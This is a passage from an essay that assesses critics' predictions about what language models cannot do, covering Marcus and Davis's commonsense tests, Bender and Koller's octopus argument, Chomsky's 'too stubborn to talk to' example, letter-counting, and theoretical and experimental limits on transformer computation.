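- The general problems remained. He listed the article's headings, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and asked whether anyone would seriously say that a model had solved one of them.
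- There had been "zero qualitative change". Newer models had seen more word sequences and still had no cognitive models of the world, so he and Davis could break them easily.
- OpenAI might have put the examples into the training data. Nobody outside could check, because the company kept the data secret.

He also pointed out that he and Davis had had little access. With about 150 borrowed queries, they could form a good hunch about a system's weaknesses but could not guarantee that any one example would hold up. This is a reasonable defence of the lists, and it fits what the two wrote in 2020. The point about training data is weaker here, since Alexander had tried new questions for that reason.

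Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis would find "lots of examples of failures" within a day, in physical, temporal and causal reasoning among others, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4 and it was basically the same architecture with more data. He expected fewer glaring errors per attempt, and thought it might take three paragraphs instead of one to make the model fail. He excluded language models combined with symbolic systems, which is software that follows explicit rules. He wrote that he could retire if language models on their own ever stopped being weak at understanding the world.

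Alexander turned the bet down on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, because he also expected them to find many failures. But he disputed that the improvement would stop. If GPT-2 could solve 20 per cent of all the reasoning problems one might give a person, and GPT-3 could solve 40 per cent, he asked, why should some later model not solve all of them? Marcus had not named any kind of problem that these models would never solve, and Alexander said that without one, the record so far was no evidence of a limit.

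He also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. The child scored 73 per cent and GPT-3 scored 63 per cent, but few people would conclude that the child has no world model. One child is a tiny sample, and children may go wrong in different ways from language models. Still, the comparison exposes a gap in the argument, because a silly answer can come from a poor world model as well as from having none.

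Steven Pinker agreed with Marcus's forecast. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he considered whether each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before and answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He added that success would not show that human language works like a GPT or that the models were approaching general intelligence.

### Davis's objection about backsliding

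Davis found a flaw in the retest. Alexander had asked only questions that the old version got wrong, so he could find where the model had improved but not where it had got worse.

In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) therefore tested the then-public version of GPT-3 on about 80 of the 2020 questions, including those GPT-3 had originally answered correctly.

| | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
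|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| June 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Some of the 2022 model's answers were worse than the 2020 model's. When asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, the 2020 model correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five.

Chance makes the problem with retesting old failures worse. If a model gets each question right 45 per cent of the time, at random, and is retested on six questions it got wrong, it will get 2.7 of them right on average without having improved at all. It has about one chance in four of getting at least four right, as Alexander's model did. (The chance is smaller if the model always fails some of the questions.) His result on the GPT-3 list was therefore weak evidence of progress. His result on the GPT-2 list was much stronger evidence, because GPT-2 had scored only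 about 20.6 per cent on a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019. At that rate, an unchanged model would have roughly a 2 per cent chance of getting five or more out of nine right.

The rerun has its own weaknesses. Its authors had rejected these questions as a measure of progress two years earlier. At the start, they had also excluded every question that a version of GPT-3 answered well, so they could not detect a decline on those. The sample is small. If one treats the tests as independent, a rise from 45 to 50 per cent is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 18.

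The strict marking also hid some progress. One answer about a diner with soup and no spoon was "fine except for the suggestion that you ask for a fork", but Davis and Marcus marked it as a failure, the same mark they gave an answer that suggested sawing a door in half. They said in the text that the 2022 version was much less likely to give bizarre answers and made subtler errors, but the table doesn't show this.

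Davis was also testing a new prompt, "Let's think step by step", which gets a model to write out a chain of thought. Marcus reported that it failed on Davis's first try. Asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, GPT-3 reasoned step by step and answered nine months. In his page of results, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis added that some of the model's answers about the cow were correct or acceptable, and that he had somewhat favoured failures when choosing examples for the page.

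### GPT-4 answers all fifteen

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and someone soon gave it all fifteen questions from Alexander's post, the nine from the GPT-2 list and the six from the GPT-3 list. According to *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*, GPT-4 answered every one correctly. The tester had asked only that answers be no longer than fifty words.

This retest also used only questions a model had failed before, so Davis's objection applies to it. But luck is unlikely to explain the perfect score, because a model that got such questions right 70 per cent of the time would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of getting all fifteen right.

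Contamination is a better explanation, and readers of the post immediately argued about it. One strongly suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on Marcus's examples. Another replied that the web pages in question print the *wrong* answers, so GPT-4 should have repeated them if it merely stitched together text it had seen, as Marcus said GPT-3 did. That reply is only half right, because Marcus and Davis explained the sensible solution under several of their examples, and Alexander's post contains a number of correct answers. A third reader changed the wording and context of a couple of questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well. That was a small test, and researchers have since altered questions far more systematically.

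The tester asked Marcus for a new set of questions that would make GPT-4 look stupid and would mostly still work on GPT-5. One reader argued more generally that if some classes of problem are hard for language models and will stay hard, someone should be able to build a benchmark from them that models keep failing year after year. Another reader defended the critics on the grounds that nobody has an exact list of what human intelligence consists of. When people call a model generally intelligent, this reader argued, it is fair to keep looking for things it lacks, whether or not the critics named them beforehand.

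Marcus posted that there was "zero doubt" that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3. But in a blog post for the Association for Computing Machinery, he complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, design or training data. Without these, he wrote, nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures. He was right that outsiders could not rule out contamination, though they could not establish it either.

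### "Robustly solved"

In December 2024 the journalist Casey Newton criticised Marcus in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. Marcus replied a day later in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, accusing Newton of missing the difference between getting a specific example right and failing on "a general class of errors". He said models could now answer the published examples, which were "presumably in the training set", but that not one of the weaknesses he and Davis had named in 2020 had been "remotely robustly solved".

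This concedes the examples and reframes the claim, which is mostly legitimate because Marcus and Davis wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 was not a *reliable* interpreter of the world and objected to answers that depend on the wording. But Marcus has not said what success rate would count as "robustly solved." It could mean that a model answers nine new questions out of ten, or that nobody can find a question it fails, a standard people don't meet either.

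Marcus's account of progress had shifted considerably by his second reply to Newton, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*. He wrote there that few sceptics would deny the rapid improvements of 2020 to 2022, and that his point was that gains had since become smaller. In August 2020, however, he and Davis had written that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit", and in June 2022 he saw no qualitative change. These statements are compatible if the improvement was rapid but all of one kind, though the earlier articles hardly suggested that.

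In February 2025, Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of all the US states with their population, area and median household income. It left out several states, and he cited mistakes like this to argue against the idea that general intelligence was near. He had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. A critic gave the same request to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI offered for $20 a month, and it listed all fifty. Marcus's report was true of GPT-4o, which hundreds of millions of people were using, but it was poor evidence about how far the technology had come, because a better model was already on sale.

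### Symbolic software around the model

In 2026 Marcus argued instead that recent systems are better because developers have put symbolic software around the language model, as he had long advised. He told Greene that this software, the harness, "is really symbolic AI". The combination of a language model and symbolic software is called neurosymbolic AI. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) makes the general case for it and argues against the hypothesis that scaling is all you need.

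Marcus's main evidence in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked that spring. He describes a central piece of the code, 3,167 lines long, as largely one big if-then conditional with 486 branch points and twelve levels of nesting. He concludes that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He adds that the first of the four steps he proposed in 2020 has happened and that the other three will follow in time.

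Marcus had proposed hybrids in 2020 and exempted them from his bet in 2022, so he did not invent this argument to excuse a failed prediction. He is also right that when a model uses a program interpreter, the interpreter does part of the work.

But the number of branches does not show what makes the product good. Testing that would require running an old model in the new harness. If scaling and training are not the reason for the improvement, the old model should do nearly as well as the new one. Marcus reports no such comparison. o1's advantage over GPT-4o also counts as evidence against him, since it comes mainly from further training of the network itself.

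The definition is also broad enough to cover GPT-3. The program that picks each next token and feeds it back into the model is a loop with conditions, and GPT-3 had one in 2020. If such a loop makes a system neurosymbolic, no pure language model has ever existed, and criticism of pure language models has never applied to a real system.

Above all, the argument does little to explain how GPT-4 answered the everyday questions in 2023. Rules for passing messages between a model and its tools contain nothing about grape juice, and knowing that a table's legs come off doesn't require a Python interpreter. GPT-4 most likely learned what it needed for those questions from text.

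Marcus was more guarded about mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a broad range of new results from an unreleased model. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system could be a legitimate step toward general intelligence, or it could be a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, with "no generality whatsoever". He asked how often the model had failed and whether it had used Lean while developing its proofs or only to check finished ones. The answers would also bear on his claim about symbolic software.

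### Which of the claims could have failed

The 2022 bet on GPT-4 is the clearest test that Marcus stated in advance. He and Davis would have lost if they had found only a handful of failures in a day with the model. Marcus set no failure rate, so the bet was easy for them to win. The condition about GPT-4's architecture would also have been hard to check because OpenAI kept the design secret. That spring, Marcus had offered Elon Musk a more demanding bet, with a list of tasks, on whether artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2029.

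The claim that Jack's top was beyond the language technology of 2020 could also have been disproved, by a system from that year that handled it. That seems not to have happened, and GPT-4's success in 2023 does not count against a claim about 2020.

Marcus set no such test for his broader claims. He never specified what score would show that a model had a "genuine causal model of the world", or how reliable it would have to be to count as trustworthy. The pilot benchmark on which GPT-2 scored 20.6 per cent could have been the start of such a test. Giving each new model the same set of secret questions of that kind could have shown whether the general weaknesses were shrinking or models were improving only on the famous examples. Marcus does not mention the benchmark in his replies to Alexander and Newton.

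His latest emphasis is on money. In November, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that studies finding weak returns for businesses seem to support his warnings about reliability, and that even if the models are improving, they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. This last claim, about speed and cost, could be true even if language models eventually answer every question he and Davis wrote.

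Alexander gave a 66 per cent probability that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning. He suggested beating a ten-year-old at such questions as a possible standard. Checking that would require giving new questions to both the model and ten-year-olds.

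## Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus, and Noam Chomsky's sentence

The linguists Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, argued from theory that a model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, however much text it is given. Their paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding; Bender and Koller, 2020), is best known for a thought experiment about an octopus. It also makes an unusually plain claim of impossibility about the sum three plus five.

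Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the paper grew out of "unending arguments on Twitter" with people who insisted that language models understand. Koller suggested writing a peer-reviewed version to end the arguments, but Bender said it did not end them.

### The octopus and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot visit or see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

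Bender and Koller think the octopus might pass as B in small talk, where a reply only has to fit the conversation. Later, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because A does all the work of finding meaning in the reply. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller write that the octopus would fail at this point, "if A hadn't been eaten by the bear before noticing the deception".

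The octopus stands for a language model, but the analogy is unfair in one respect. Two castaways have probably never discussed bears, while a model is trained on survival guides and news reports of bear attacks. Bender and Koller answer that the octopus can listen for as long as it likes, because their argument doesn't depend on the amount of text. They may be right about whether the octopus understands, but whether it can send useful advice to A surely depends on what it has overheard.

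### The argument from form to meaning

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation, a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. An intent is about something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" has a window in mind. The argument then runs as follows:

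1. Meaning links expressions to something that is not language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only the expressions.
3. Nobody can work out the pairs from one half of them.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

LeCun's complaint was that people leave physical common sense out of their writing. This argument would hold even if they had written everything down.

The third step is the most open to question. Bender and Koller support it with two further thought experiments. In one, someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and asks it to predict what a program will print. In the other, someone trains a model on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, then asks it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" and say that this is the point, because the training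 data lack what the tests require.

But a learner can infer a good deal about one half of the pairs from the other half. Bender and Koller concede that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short checks that state what a program should return for a given input. They argue that a learner could use these only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. That seems wrong, because training can teach a network to use the tests without such help. If a unit test states that the square of 7 must equal 49, a network that computes squares will predict "49" better than one that doesn't, so training pushes the network towards computing squares.

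*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) analyzes mathematically what a learner could get from "assertions", pieces of text that reveal whether two expressions have the same value. If each expression's value stays the same wherever it occurs, the learner can build representations that preserve which expressions are equivalent from assertions alone. If values can change with context, as the value of "it" does, the task can become uncomputable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case. So the third step is too strong for some simple languages but may be right for languages like English. Even when the task is uncomputable, it can still be easy in most of the cases people meet.

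Comparisons of language models with vision models also provide evidence about the photographs. A language model represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists. Vision models do the same with images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the word embeddings of text models onto the embeddings of vision models accurately enough to find the right visual concept from a word's embedding alone. Such a map could not work if text held no information about what coconuts and dogs look like.

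A defender of the octopus argument can reply that someone has to build the map, often from known pairs of words and pictures, and that the map supplies the connection to the world that the model lacks. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that Bender and Koller ask whether a model understands English expressions, and that a model might have internal representations of coconuts without understanding anything in their sense.

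### Three plus five

In two appendices, Bender and Koller put GPT-2 in the octopus's place, using a version with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the full model. They wrote the call for help into a story in which a survivalist is about to tell Robinson what to do with the sticks, and printed the first five continuations the model generated. One was advice to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, and later give the bear all the sticks. Another was to put the sticks over your head so that "your heart will stop". A third was only the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to "just hug it and die".

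Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words tend to occur near "bear" and "sticks". They thought its advice was useless because it did not know what the words meant.

The other prompt was "Three plus five equals". Four of GPT-2's five continuations gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. Bender and Koller took this to show that the sum was too hard for GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM". They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text, and they set no limit on its size.

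Five samples are too few to establish the claim about GPT-2. If GPT-2 wrote "eight" one time in ten, a set of five samples would still contain no "eight" 59 per cent of the time.

The part about "any pure LM" is an impossibility claim, and it was false before the conference at which they presented the paper. In May 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had answered every two-digit addition in a large test correctly, after seeing some worked examples in the prompt. That summer GPT-3 also solved Davis and Marcus's slightly harder problem about the frogs on a log. The original GPT-3 had trained only on predicting text, so it was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition. (Its trouble with longer numbers is a separate matter.)

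Bender and Koller's own theory gave them no reason to claim that a model would not complete "three plus five equals". The word "eight" often follows that phrase in text, and the octopus is excellent at learning which words follow which, so it could complete the sum from memory while knowing nothing about numbers. They seem to have slipped from saying that a model would not understand the sum to saying that it would not produce the answer.

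The evidence about the bear is less direct. MakeUseOf's *Can ChatGPT Save Your Life in the Wilderness* reports that ChatGPT told someone hunted by a pack of wolves to stay calm, not run, look big and keep eye contact. It gave similar advice about fighting a bear. This is far better than anything GPT-2 produced, but MakeUseOf didn't use the original prompt or ask for a weapon made of sticks.

ChatGPT is also not a pure language model, because OpenAI trained it further on human feedback. Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from more than text prediction, and they mention dialogues with a record of whether communication succeeded as one promising extra source. Human ratings of a model's answers plausibly count as such data. So ChatGPT's advice doesn't refute the paper, but nor does the paper prove that ChatGPT lacks understanding. Hardly anyone now uses a model trained on text prediction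 alone.

### Whether good answers were ever the point

The octopus is most naturally defended as an illustration rather than a forecast. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at Bender's university, made part of this case in July 2020 in a critical essay, *To Dissect an Octopus*, where he called the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". On this reading, the bear scenario helps readers imagine what a lack of meaning would be like, but the thesis rests on the definition of meaning, so even perfect answers would not refute it.

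Other researchers confused the two readings almost at once. Bowman complained in 2021 that papers were citing Bender and Koller as if they had found a flaw in how particular models perform. One paper cited them to support a new training technique, although a model trained that way would still learn from form alone.

The blogger segyges argues in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the thesis, even if true, is irrelevant to what models can do. He thinks the confusion does harm, because people who believe that language models cannot work for mass surveillance will not try to stop a government from using them for it.

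However, Bender and Koller did make predictions about behaviour. They wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and that the octopus's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who understands. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reasonably reads them as saying that more complicated queries would necessarily expose the octopus. *You Are Not a Parrot*, a 2023 New York Magazine profile of Bender, also reasonably presented the paper as an illustration of what language models can and cannot do.

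"Sufficiently sensitive" and "eventually" have no defined limits, so if a model passes a test, one can always say that the test was not sensitive enough. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) also objects that the octopus test shares severe drawbacks with the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. The catapult scene shows one such drawback, because the octopus passes when A interprets its reply generously.

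Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would fail because people constantly have new things to say, so it "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". If so, models should do well on familiar requests and badly on new ones, which anyone can check by writing new ones. But this argument doesn't account for learning a procedure. The rule for adding numbers fits in a few lines and covers infinitely many sums. A network that learns rules of this kind from text can answer questions that nobody has asked before, and GPT-4's answer about the ice cube in the black box looks like an example.

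They also named one result that would seem to contradict them. Some translation systems learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. If these ever matched systems trained on translations, meaning might after all be learnable from form. But they immediately offered another conclusion, that accurate translation does not require understanding. (General language models have since become good translators, though the web contains many translated passages, so they don't meet the condition exactly.)

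The bear example presents the same choice. Bender and Koller wrote that helping A "requires the ability to map accurately between words and real-world entities". If a pure language model gives A good advice, either it learned that mapping from text or the advice never required it. A defender can save the thesis by choosing the second option, but if they do this for every new task, the thesis predicts nothing about what a model will write. Bender and Koller also attributed GPT-2's bad advice to its ignorance of meaning, so good advice from a system of the same kind has to count against their thesis to some degree.

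Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, tested a similar expectation on GPT-3. He told Quanta Magazine that when his group got access to the model, he planned to ask it logic questions, watch it fail and show his colleagues that it was "a party trick". After several attempts, he had to tell them that it was "definitely much more" than that.

### What Bender and Koller said later

Bender has not conceded. In the same April 2025 collection of interviews, she described an "enormous shift" in her field towards chatbots and "related synthetic text-extruding machines", and said, "I believe it to be a dead end." Undated slides from a later talk by Bender still include a section on why language models don't "understand", based on the 2020 paper. These are judgements about understanding and the direction of research, so a model's answer to a bear question could not refute them.

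Koller seems to have said nothing in public about what later models mean for the paper. In the interviews, he comes up only when Bender describes how they came to write it, and it would be unfair to attribute her later views to him. Neither of them seems to have withdrawn the sentence about "any pure LM", although they could do so without weakening their main thesis.

### Too stubborn to talk to

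On 8 March 2023 the New York Times published *The false promise of ChatGPT*, an essay by the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. They object that language models incorporate a flawed conception of language. *Uncle Noam got it wrong in New York* (2023) reproduces posts in which Bender, also a critic of the models, wrote that Chomsky "gets it largely wrong" and that the debate over whether people are born with a universal grammar is "completely beside the point here". Her own objection is that the models lack a connection to anything outside language.

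Their example turns on a small difference in grammar:

| Sentence | Who would be talking? |
|---|---|
| John is too stubborn to talk to Bill. | John, to Bill |
| John is too stubborn to talk to. | Other people, to John |

English speakers get this right without thinking, although the sentences differ by only one word. The essay gives a reason a program might get it wrong. If "an apple" is dropped from "John ate an apple", the sentence means that John ate something or other. A program that followed this pattern would take the second sentence in the table to mean that John will not talk to someone or other.

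Chomsky and colleagues hedged their prediction. They wrote that such programs "may well predict, incorrectly" that the sentence has this meaning, so one correct answer cannot refute the prediction. But they used the example to support an unhedged claim, that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious". Fortune (2023) reported on the essay the same day and wrote that the technology might never be capable of the original and thoughtful discussions that humans excel at.

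They justified the prediction by saying that the programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". This is a weak reason, because most English speakers can't explain the rule either and still understand the sentence. It also dated quickly, as OpenAI released GPT-4 six days later and linguists found that the model could produce coherent analyses of sentence structure.

Readers tried Chomsky's sentence straight away. In a March 2023 thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, titled *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"*, someone asked ChatGPT what the sentence meant. ChatGPT answered that John is "unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions". That is the right reading, since John can only refuse to listen if other people are talking to him.

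It is still only one answer, and explanations of the sentence were probably in the training data, because Chomsky had used it in his books since the 1980s. A better test would use new sentences with the same structure, such as "The landlord is too vain to argue with", and ask who would be arguing. The model should also answer correctly for "The landlord is too vain to argue", which has a different answer.

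Later tests of grammar have gone beyond this sentence, and some support the essay's general suspicion. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, including Marcus (2025), tested o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They report that it failed to generalise basic rules of phrase structure. It also failed on nonsensical comparisons such as "More people have been to Russia than I have". Such sentences fool many people at first too, so this failure does not clearly distinguish the model from a human reader. OpenAI had released stronger models by the time the paper appeared in December 2025.

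None of the three authors seems to have responded to the tests of their sentence. Chomsky had little time to do so before his severe stroke in June 2023.

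## Counting letters and multiplying numbers

GPT-2's mistakes with three plus five and with plates of cookies seemed to show that it didn't understand numbers. Critics of later models gave more technical reasons for failure, arguing that a language model has no access to individual letters or cannot do enough computation before it answers. Some of these arguments rest on theorems, which are still correct, but by 2025 a model could multiply much longer numbers than critics had used as examples.

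### Three tokens and ten letters

In 2024 many people noticed that ChatGPT and other leading models said "strawberry" contains two r's. A blogger, legoktm (2024), in *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, showed what GPT-4 receives in place of the word:

| Token | Number the model receives | r's in the token |
|---|---|---|
| str | 496 | 1 |
| aw | 675 | 0 |
| berry | 15717 | 2 |

Nothing about the number 15717 shows that "berry" contains two r's. A model has to pick that up from other text, such as spelling lessons and dictionaries, and then add one, nought and two. When legoktm put a space between the letters, so that each became a separate token, ChatGPT correctly answered three. (The trick had not always worked for legoktm before.)

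Roaming Pigs' undated article *Why AI Can't Count the R's in Strawberry* describes letter-counting as an operation "the architecture cannot perform, no matter how capable it becomes at everything else". That doesn't follow from the fact that models read tokens instead of letters. Someone who learns English by ear hears no letters either, but can still learn how words are spelt. *The Strawberry Problem*, by Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, calls tokenisation a "fundamental limitation", yet in its experiments on 19 artificial tasks that isolate work with letters, models did gain the ability, suddenly and late in training. These results support the much weaker claim that tokens make spelling slow to learn.

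Tokens may not even be the main problem. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) describes an experiment in which the researchers forced models to read a word as single letters. The models still miscounted, and the researchers rejected the token explanation. A model that sees ten separate letters still has to count them, and a review of the rival explanations, *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), mentions reasoning before answering as a proposed remedy. For example, a model can spell the word out and keep a tally:

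s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3

OpenAI used the strawberry question to demonstrate o1 in September 2024, and o1 answered it correctly. By then the question was famous, so a less familiar word would have been a better test.

Most published research on letter-counting reports failures. *CharBench* (2025) gives an average accuracy of 50 per cent across the models tested and 71 per cent for the best, GPT-4o. Counting a letter was the easiest of the tasks, which also included finding a letter's position. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small models from the Gemma and Qwen families answered "1" to most questions, whatever the word. These models are far weaker than the best available.

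*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (October 2024) claims that the design of these models, from small ones to the largest, "prevents" them from counting by internal computation alone. The claim doesn't rule out counting by writing the steps down, but it still needs more conditions. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) proves that a model can count tokens internally if its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) are at least as long as its vocabulary. A one-layer model with much shorter embeddings cannot work out how often the most frequent token occurs. But there are only 26 letters, and many current models are larger than the theory requires for counting them, so this theorem doesn't explain the trouble with "strawberry".

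### What a model can compute in one pass

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads assign weights to the other positions in the text and combine information from them using those weights. If the model has to answer immediately, it has the same number of layers for combining ten thousand symbols as for combining ten.

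The standard example of a task this might make impossible is parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any single symbol changes the answer, so the model must take every symbol into account. Hahn (2019) proved two results about parity in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. Both assume that the model answers in one pass and that the number of layers and heads stays fixed as the string grows.

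The stronger result also assumes "hard" attention, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that for any such transformer, a small share of the symbols can be set so that they draw the attention of every head. The output then depends on at most a fixed number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Flipping one of the other remaining symbols changes the right answer but not the transformer's, so no hard-attention transformer computes parity at every length.

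Real models use "soft" attention, which spreads weight over many positions. Hahn proved a weaker limit for soft attention than for hard attention. Changing one symbol in a string of *n* symbols moves the final internal values by an amount proportional to 1/*n*, so the model's confidence in the right answer fades as the string grows. Hahn could not show that the model's answers would be wrong, and noted that proving an equally strong limit for soft attention would settle a major open problem in computer science.

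Such a proof is impossible for parity, because Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. They also restored its confidence with layer normalisation, a routine step that rescales a layer's values. The claim that transformers cannot compute parity therefore holds for transformers with hard attention but not for transformers in general, though training may not find the solution they built.

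William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a more general limit, which they restate in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). In one pass, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ is roughly the set of problems that a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve if each gate can count how many of its inputs are on.

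Five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, and someone reads out a long list of swaps. Working out where the ball ends up is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. No transformer of this kind can solve it in one pass for lists of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

Circuits with gates that can count can easily compute parity, and they can also multiply two numbers. The theorem therefore rules out neither task, although people often cite such limits to explain failures at these tasks.

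### Keeping a running tally

The obstacle disappears if the model is allowed to write out its work before it answers. Given the string 101101, for example, the model goes from left to right and writes, after each symbol, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even |

Each word depends only on the previous word and the next symbol, so there are four cases to learn. The last word gives the answer, which is that the number of 1s is even. A string of a thousand symbols needs a thousand words, but no step gets harder. The same method works for the cups, with the ball's current position as the tally.

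Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much this adds. Their main result is that a transformer can imitate *t* steps of an ordinary computer program (formally, a Turing machine) by writing *t* intermediate tokens. What it can do then depends on how much it writes for an input of length *n*:

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more |
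| About *n* | Anything that needs only a fixed number of states, such as parity or the cups |
| About *n*² | Also decide whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

These constructions assume an idealised attention that gives equal weight to all the top-scoring positions, and a slightly generalised layer normalisation. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar theorem by Li and colleagues for models with fixed precision. With a chain of thought, a model with a constant number of layers can solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problems got longer.

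The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Haotian Ye, who worked on another proof of this kind as an undergraduate, made the same point in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025).

### LeCun on computation per token

Yann LeCun made an informal version of the one-pass argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (at 1:11:31). He called the reasoning in language models "very, very primitive" because "the amount of computation that is spent per token produced is constant". A model does the same work per token whether a question is easy, hard or impossible to answer, while people spend longer on hard questions. LeCun said "Yeah" before Fridman had finished asking whether this was a fundamental flaw.

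The premise is very nearly right. (Attention does slightly more work per token as the text gets longer.) But LeCun also said that the total is proportional to the number of tokens produced:

total computation = computation per token × number of tokens

A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering does roughly 10,000 times as much computation as one that answers in a single token. The flaw therefore limits models that answer immediately and models that cannot tell when a question needs more writing. LeCun could still object that writing so much is wasteful, which is true for arithmetic.

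### The "Faith and Fate" experiments

Dziri, Lu and colleagues ran the best-known tests of multiplication for *Faith and Fate* (2023). Between January and May 2023, they gave several models multiplication problems, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and problems that involved picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without picking two adjacent numbers. The models' accuracy in multiplication fell sharply as the numbers got longer. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59 per cent of the time, and two four-digit numbers 4 per cent of the time.

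They then showed GPT-4 worked examples with every step written out. This raised its score on three-digit numbers to 92 per cent, but it stayed near zero on the hardest problems. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data, but got only 2 per cent right when multiplying four-digit numbers by three-digit ones, a size it had not been trained on. Accuracy fell in the same way when they fine-tuned on written steps. To test whether the way numbers are split into tokens caused the errors, they trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch with one token per digit, and it failed even on three-digit numbers.

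Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the procedure and were piecing together fragments of calculations from their training data. Fragments in correct answers did appear more often in that data than fragments in wrong answers. When GPT-3 wrote out its steps for four-digit by two-digit problems, 82 per cent of its correct final answers had at least one mistake in the working, so it had probably recalled some of those answers. Models also often got the first and last digits right, which takes no long calculation. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

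Much of the paper is hedged. Dziri and colleagues write that the models "could be inherently limited", and that they lacked the money and access to take the tests further. In one sentence, however, they make a stronger claim, attributing the failures to the models' autoregressive nature (they produce each token from the ones before) and saying that the problem "cannot be resolved by instructing the model" to write out its working. Dziri (2023) repeats the claim almost word for word in *Faith and fate*, a blog post of 17 November.

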